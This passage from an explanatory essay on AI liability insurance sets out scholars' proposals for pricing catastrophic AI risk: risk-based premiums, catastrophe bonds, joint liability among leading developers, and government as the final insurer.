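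The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one well enough to charge them different prices. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but thinks insurers could charge more for larger operations and riskier uses, and refuse cover to developers without certain protections. These measures might discourage a developer from deploying a dangerous system widely, even if they did little to make the system safer.

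A $2 billion policy would cover only 2% of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for losses too large for the insurance market to cover. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, so they would want higher interest from a developer they considered dangerous. Friedman, writing for Lawfare, would make the leading developers jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Trout suggests that the government act as the final insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. This would give victims the most reliable source of money, but if the government charged too little, taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous developers.
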